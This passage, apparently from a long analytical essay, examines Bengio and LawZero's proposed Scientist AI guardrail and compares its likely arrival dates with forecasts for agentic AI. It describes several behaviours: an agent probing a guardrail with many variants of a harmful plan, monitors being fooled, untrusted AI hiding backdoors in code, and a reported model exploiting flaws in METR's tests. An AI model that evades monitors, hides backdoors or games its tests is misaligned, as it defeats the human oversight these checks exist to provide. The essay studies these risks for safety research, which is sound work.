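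Finally, a single arrival date is misleading when developers adopt only part of a method. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that recent frontier models use linear attention, which includes Kimi Delta Attention, only in combination with other kinds of attention. In Kimi K3, about every fourth layer still uses full attention, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. State-space models were supposed to replace attention but have so far replaced only some of it. Someone who counted only complete replacement would record no progress, even though partial replacement already makes large models faster.

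## Which parts of this record apply to the Scientist AI?

No published work appears to report a fully trained Scientist AI, so it has no track record of its own. Most of its parts resemble older methods that do have one, some much more closely than others.

### How the design works

Bengio and colleagues (2026) describe three stages: rewriting the training data, making predictions, and releasing the answers through a guardrail.

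Contextualization rewrites raw text as statements that are either true or false. If an advertisement claims that a supplement prevents colds, the rewritten record states that a named company made this claim in a particular place on a particular date, which is true even if the supplement does not prevent colds. Only direct measurements, program outputs, proven statements and hypotheses take the plain form, "the supplement prevents colds".

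The Predictor's target is the posterior over statements, which combines a prior over theories of the world with all the rewritten data. Whenever the data contain a claim, the Explainer must propose, as one possible reason someone made it, that the claim is true. For example, a company may say that its supplement prevents colds because it does, or because the company wants to sell it. Training therefore makes the Predictor estimate whether claims are true, even on subjects where the data contain few verified facts.

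The Explainer also helps after training. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete an old database, and the Explainer suggests the statement "another program still uses this database". The Predictor gives the statement a probability of 0.3, and estimates the risk of harm at 0.9 if it is true and 0.01 if it is false. The overall risk is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.277.

Twenty such statements would have about a million combinations of true and false, so the system samples some combinations and averages the results. This Monte Carlo averaging adds its own error. In the database example, ten samples would all come up "false" about 3% of the time, and a guardrail with a 5% limit would then allow the deletion. With 30 samples, the chance of wrongly allowing it falls to about 0.03%, so a little more computation mostly solves this problem.

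| Part | Closest past method | Record of that method | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Prior-fitted networks | First place on benchmarks for tables | No simulator supplies the training data |
| Explainer | GFlowNets and other amortized samplers | Accurate on small causal graphs, but can miss clusters | Proposes statements in ordinary language |
| Monte Carlo averaging | Deep ensembles | Better probabilities for several times the computation | One network averages over statements |

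The rewriting has no close counterpart among the methods in the earlier sections, so their record can't tell us how hard it will be.

### A posterior over statements

The main computational burden of Bayesian deep learning doesn't apply directly to the Scientist AI. Like TabPFN, the Predictor has a single set of weights, so it doesn't require storing a huge covariance matrix or thousands of copies of the network. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues chose amortized inference over Markov chain Monte Carlo, partly because the chains have trouble moving between distant modes.

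Averaging still takes some computation for each answer. If the Explainer proposes ten sets of five statements, the Predictor has to make about 60 estimates, because each set needs five truth values and one final answer. That is a lot for a guardrail that checks every action, but language models already produce thousands of tokens of reasoning to answer one hard question.

Part of the old problem returns because the Predictor's weights are a point estimate. Two Predictors trained from different random starts might give different answers to an unusual question, and a user with only one of them wouldn't know. The 2025 proposal uses the term "computational uncertainty" for error that more computation would remove. It suggests using existing methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty to put confidence intervals around the Predictor's probabilities. Deep ensembles are one such method, but they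 would multiply the computation again.

The answers will also be hard to check. DINGO's developers could compare their network with a slow but established sampler, whereas nobody can compute the exact posterior over statements about the world. Outside small artificial problems, developers would have to rely mostly on consistency tests. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing the Predictor's answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements, and to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or a fact. These tests can expose mistakes, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

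### What if the Explainer misses something?

The Explainer is an amortized sampler, so it can overlook a whole cluster of explanations. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues compared the search for good theories to a visually impaired person looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. That person can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every point on the map. The researchers propose giving the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses, so that it at least considers the explanations people already know. That should help in medicine, but less against a new kind of cyberattack that an AI agent has just invented.

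An omission does less harm in the 2026 design than in an ordinary sampler, because the Explainer only chooses which statements to consider and the Predictor supplies their probabilities. A perfect Predictor would put the risk of deleting the database at 27.7% whether or not the Explainer included the other program. But a perfect Predictor wouldn't need an Explainer, and a real one needs it most where its direct answers are poor. The Explainer also chooses which unobserved statements the Predictor is trained on, so the Predictor is likely to be inaccurate about the same things the Explainer omits.

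Blind spots matter for the safety case too. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by training loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on how much training can increase that share within a group. The argument for expecting a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

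Their argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They give this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

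The errors might be far from independent. If a Predictor never learned that long, flattering conversations can make people dependent on a chatbot, this one gap could cause all 10,000 errors without any hidden goal. The probability of the whole pattern would then be close to the probability of the gap. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that the argument can fail if harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

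### A prior that nobody can simulate

TabPFN's developers could write a program that draws a rule and generates a table from it. The equivalent program for a Scientist AI would draw a random theory of the world, then simulate everything that people in that world would measure and write. Almost none of these simulated worlds would look like ours. The Scientist AI therefore has to start from real data and search for theories that explain them, which is why it can miss explanations.

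The 2025 proposal recovers some of the advantage of a simulator. Once the system has learned some theories, it uses them to generate synthetic examples, and a neural network trains on these examples to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on one page of code. AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from those rules. But the programmers already knew the rules of Go, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have generally been less successful when the system has to learn the rules itself. If a learned theory is wrong, the synthetic examples will contain the same mistake.

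The prior also depends on the language in which the system writes its theories, because each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability. In the earlier example, two equally good theories put the probability of harm at 98% and 2%, for an average of 50%. If the alarming theory takes five more bits to write, which is less than one letter takes up in an ordinary text file, its weight falls to 1/33 and the estimated risk to 4.9%, just under the 5% limit.

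This example exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a real system would average over many theories and might find evidence that separates them. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that the guardrail could block an action that is harmful under any plausible interpretation of the safety rules. That approach would depend less on exact weights. They consider the choice of language important but don't settle it.

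### Does a compact explanation have to be true?

Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the best theories will include facts about the world, because one fact can explain many separate claims. For example, if a supplement prevents colds, that helps explain what doctors, patients and advertisers write about it.

The strength of this argument depends on how the claims arose. Suppose five newspapers report that a bridge has closed, and each is nine times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. If they investigated independently, the evidence favors a closure by 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If four copied the fifth, it favors a closure by only 9 to 1. The Predictor therefore has to learn who copies whom, or it will treat a widely repeated falsehood as well supported. The rewritten records should help because they keep the source and date of each claim.

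*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that ordinary language models reproduce common human falsehoods, which is consistent with a training objective that has no built-in preference for truth. These models don't separate claims from facts as the Scientist AI would, so this doesn't refute the design, but it suggests that compressing text may not be enough to make a model favor truth. Bengio and colleagues treat the assumption as one that experiments must test.

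### Rare questions about harm

A guardrail can be very good on average and still fail at its job, whereas TabPFN can win a benchmark by being slightly better on most tables. Suppose 10% of the training questions are about harm, and the Predictor gets one in 1,000 of these wrong, giving a risk of 1% instead of 27.7%. Each error adds 0.69 nats to the log loss for that question, but the average over all questions rises by only 0.00007. IVON's modest improvement on the largest GPT-2 model was over 400 times as large, at about 0.03 nats per token, though on a different task. A developer who watched only the average loss would probably never notice the guardrail's errors.

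Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give harm questions a minimum weight, though they don't say how much. They also define a standard of caution. At one setting, the Predictor fails if it gives an event a probability below 5% when the true posterior probability is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, but the proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions it receives. They accept that any real Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions.

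An AI agent might also search for those questions. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 1,000, and the agent submits 1,000 versions of the same plan. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version gets through. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover such deliberate attacks, although it predicts that the rewriting will provide some protection against hidden instructions in text.

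They also answer the objection that exact Bayesian inference is impossible. Their accuracy claims concern what happens as data and computation grow, and for a finite system they recommend safety margins and withholding an answer when uncertainty is large. If the risk limit is 5% and the Predictor's error is at most three percentage points, the guardrail should approve only actions with an estimated risk below 2%. If the error could reach five points, the guardrail could never safely approve anything. The margin is useful only if developers know how large the error is and can keep it small, and the paper leaves measuring it to future work.

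On safety, Bengio and colleagues reply that an approximation error doesn't reward the Predictor for steering events. That is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals, but it doesn't help with ordinary mistakes, and the paper's safety claims exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated errors.

### What the 2026 paper leaves open

| Part of the argument | What the paper provides | What is missing |
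|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Requirements for the rewritten data | A complete algorithm |
| Training objective | A requirement that only the exact posterior minimizes it | A specific objective that works at scale |
| Accuracy | An argument for ever more data and computation | Error bounds for a finite system |
| Language ability | An argument that none need be lost | An experimental test |
| Guardrail | An assumption that it would be safe with the exact posterior | A check for a particular harm and deployment |

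The argument about language ability is that the Predictor could still do what an ordinary language model does by estimating the probability of statements such as "the next word of this letter is *rain*". The rewritten data can therefore keep the necessary information, but a network may not learn to use it as efficiently. Diffusion language models needed much more training computation because of this kind of inefficiency, and nobody knows how much more a Scientist AI would need.

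Unlike Bayesian adapters, the full version also can't start from a pretrained language model, because Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to learn only from rewritten data. They would still accept experiments with a fine-tuned language model as evidence that the approach improves safety and reasoning. A good result would support the data rewriting and the training objective, but it wouldn't show that these methods can produce an equally capable model from scratch.

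When it announced the paper in July 2026, LawZero said that the team was proposing experiments to test its assumptions. In late November, LawZero's research page still didn't list a trained Scientist AI, and that same month Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the Scientist AI as a system researchers were still building. LawZero's page did feature an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model might use such signals to recognize that it is in training, but the experiment doesn't test the Predictor or the Explainer.

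## What dates follow for a Scientist AI, and how do they compare with agentic AI?

Bengio and LawZero have given no completion date for a full Scientist AI. The closest thing to a deadline is for the first stage. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" people could build AI without hidden goals, a claim about feasibility rather than timing. In April he was more specific, telling the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that the work would not take a decade, because it can reuse the tools behind today's leading models. He said the coming year or two would require a lot of engineering. He wants a plan that yields an "anytime answer", meaning that LawZero would start with a rough system that doesn't meet all the conditions of its safety proofs, then improve it for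 as long as time allows.

### Guardrail or full replacement?

A guardrail only has to score the risk of another system's actions. The 2025 proposal requires it to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, but Bengio said in an April 2026 interview that it would need less computing power because it specializes in predicting harm. These statements can both be true if judging an action is easier than planning one. But Bengio also warned that agents can find loopholes in a less capable monitor, so it is still uncertain whether a guardrail can use less computing power.

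A full replacement would itself be an agent, built on the same honest predictor. Bengio expects it to need about as much computing power as the leading models at the time. LawZero's July 2026 safety case doesn't cover such agents, although LawZero's researchers are working on them. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, that the immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models, and that "maybe" there will eventually be a new model to compete with ChatGPT and Claude.

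LawZero plans two kinds of experiment to persuade others to fund the full version. In one, it would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and track whether honesty improves as training continues. Most of the open-weight models it has tried so far lose benchmark points after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because they had overfitted the benchmarks. This makes it hard to show that LawZero's own fine-tuning does no damage.

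### LawZero's resources

LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million and over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. (Be Giant reports $40 million, probably in Canadian dollars.) In July 2026, Patriquin reported that LawZero had a staff of about 40 and hoped to reach 100 within a year and well over 300 later. That month LawZero also announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA but did not disclose its size.

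LawZero announced its largest funding in September 2026, up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany.

In April Bengio had predicted funding in the hundreds of millions, which he called "peanuts" compared with what the leading companies have. He thought it would be enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. So LawZero can probably afford to build a guardrail and run its small experiments, but the full version depends on a company, a government or a very large donor.

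Even research assistance is expensive. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays OpenAI's figure that its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A hundred researchers doing the same 250 days a year would spend $60 million annually, roughly a quarter of the Canadian and German commitment.

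### Published dates for agentic AI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, as of March 2026, and warns that its tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months. If that continues, the horizon $n$ months after March 2026 is

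$$16 \times 2^{n/4} \text{ hours}.$$

It would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in spring 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in summer 2028.

There are good reasons to doubt that extrapolation. METR (2026) reported in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, because the model exploited flaws in the tests so often. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on tasks that required judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

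Agents also do much worse in real work than the benchmark suggests. At OpenAI they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's trend are badly misleading. He makes the same criticism of the AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario and recent updates predict explosive progress fairly soon. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so its percentages may not track ability exactly. They still suggest that a 16-hour horizon on a benchmark corresponds to only a few hours in practice.

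The evidence for early dates comes largely from inside the companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR saw no major obstacle for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

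Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *Research acceleration* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. To meet the report's definition, an AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so agents could need a guardrail long before they meet it.

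| Basis | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz's naive extrapolation | Full recursive self-improvement | By about November 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| METR's trend, extended | Half of tasks that take a person a year | Summer 2028 |
| Superforecasters' median | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 |
| Experts' median | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 |

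### Three scenarios

The scenarios below all measure the time from February 2025, when Bengio and colleagues published their proposal, until a guardrail catches harmful actions better than the monitors companies already use. They use March 2028 as the early date for agentic AI and February 2050 as the late one.

In the slowest scenario, the Scientist AI takes as long to reach the frontier as methods that put a posterior on network weights. Bayesian neural networks have gone 34 years without reaching it, so 34 years is a minimum estimate of the delay, which gives a date of 2059.

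The middle scenario assumes that Scientist AI will take as long to develop as prior-fitted networks, which took about four years to go from their first paper in 2021 to clearly outperforming boosted trees in 2025. The same delay gives a date of February 2029.

The fastest scenario assumes that a Scientist AI can be built by giving the existing language-model recipe a new objective. Based on LawZero's own plan, it puts the first working guardrail in mid-2027, about two and a half years after the proposal. The delays in the other two scenarios are based on the historical record.

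Any of these delays could be far off. Suppose there is about a two-in-three chance that the true delay is between half and twice the central figure, $m$. If the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, the chance of arrival within $t$ months is

$$F(t) = \Phi\bigl(\log_2(t/m)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. By late November 2026, 21 months had passed without a guardrail, and March 2028 comes 37 months after the proposal. The chance of arriving by March 2028 is therefore

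$$\frac{F(37) - F(21)}{1 - F(21)}.$$

For prior-fitted networks, $m$ is 48 months, so the chance is (0.354 − 0.117)/(1 − 0.117), or 27%.

The table puts the full version three years after the guardrail, on the further assumption that it will take that long to raise billions of dollars, rewrite a frontier-size training set, and train and test the model.

| Scenario | Guardrail: central date | Guardrail before March 2028 | Guardrail before February 2050 | Full version: central date | Full version before February 2050 |
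|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight posteriors (34 years) | 2059 | Under 0.1% | 33% | 2062 | 26% |
| Prior-fitted networks (4 years) | February 2029 | 27% | Over 99% | February 2032 | 99% |
| New objective, existing recipe (2.5 years) | August 2027 | 45% | Over 99% | August 2030 | Over 99% |

The 45% is below one half, even though the central date is before March 2028, because part of the range has already passed. With equal weight on each scenario, a guardrail has about a 24% chance of arriving before March 2028. For Mowshowitz's date of November 2027, the chances fall to 36% in the fastest scenario and 20% in the middle one.

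The full version is not ready by March 2028 in any scenario. Even if it took only 16 months longer than the guardrail, instead of three years, the guardrail would have to be ready now for the full version to meet that date.

These percentages assume that the method works eventually. A one-in-three chance that it never does would lower them all by about a third. They also depend heavily on the choice of precedent. The median delay for alternative methods in general, 16 years, would put the guardrail in 2041, well after the early agentic dates but before the late ones.

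### What drives the fast and slow paths?

The fast path depends on the new objective training about as efficiently as the old one. Bengio argues that it will, because very little else changes. A Scientist AI can use the same network designs, the same gradient descent and much the same text, so improvements that companies make to ordinary models carry over. LawZero can also start the guardrail from a model that someone else has trained. The guardrail doesn't need a perfect posterior to be useful, because current monitors have obvious weaknesses. Bengio describes them as either small networks that a clever agent can fool or large language models that may themselves be dishonest.

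But LawZero has yet to publish an objective that works at scale. Diffusion language models, the closest precedent for training familiar networks with a new objective, have trailed the frontier for over five years. If the fastest scenario allows five years instead of two and a half, the chance that a Scientist AI arrives before March 2028 falls from 45% to 19%.

The slow path holds only if the posterior itself is the bottleneck, whether it covers weights or statements. In that case, LawZero could demonstrate a product in 2027 and still be decades from reliable probabilities for rare and unfamiliar harms. The product would be another monitor, better than some but with blind spots nobody could measure. The 34-year delay is still hard to justify, because the Predictor has only one set of weights.

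A more moderate case for delay doesn't require such pessimism about the mathematics. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, summarizes critics as arguing that frontier AI advances so fast, and costs so much to match, that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. If horizons keep doubling every four months, a guardrail delayed by a year will have to work on agents with horizons eight times as long. Companies also have to adopt it, and Bengio thinks the main obstacle is a lack of attention, since competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. The case for delay is much stronger for the full version, which needs the companies' money and computing power, than for a guardrail they could add to existing systems.

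AI agents could speed up LawZero's engineering too, though probably less than they speed up the leading companies, which can use their own unreleased models. Bengio has asked companies not to let untrusted AI systems design the next generation, because such systems could hide backdoors in code too complicated for people to check. LawZero would have to guard against the same risk if agents wrote much of the Scientist AI's code, and careful checking would use up some of the time saved.
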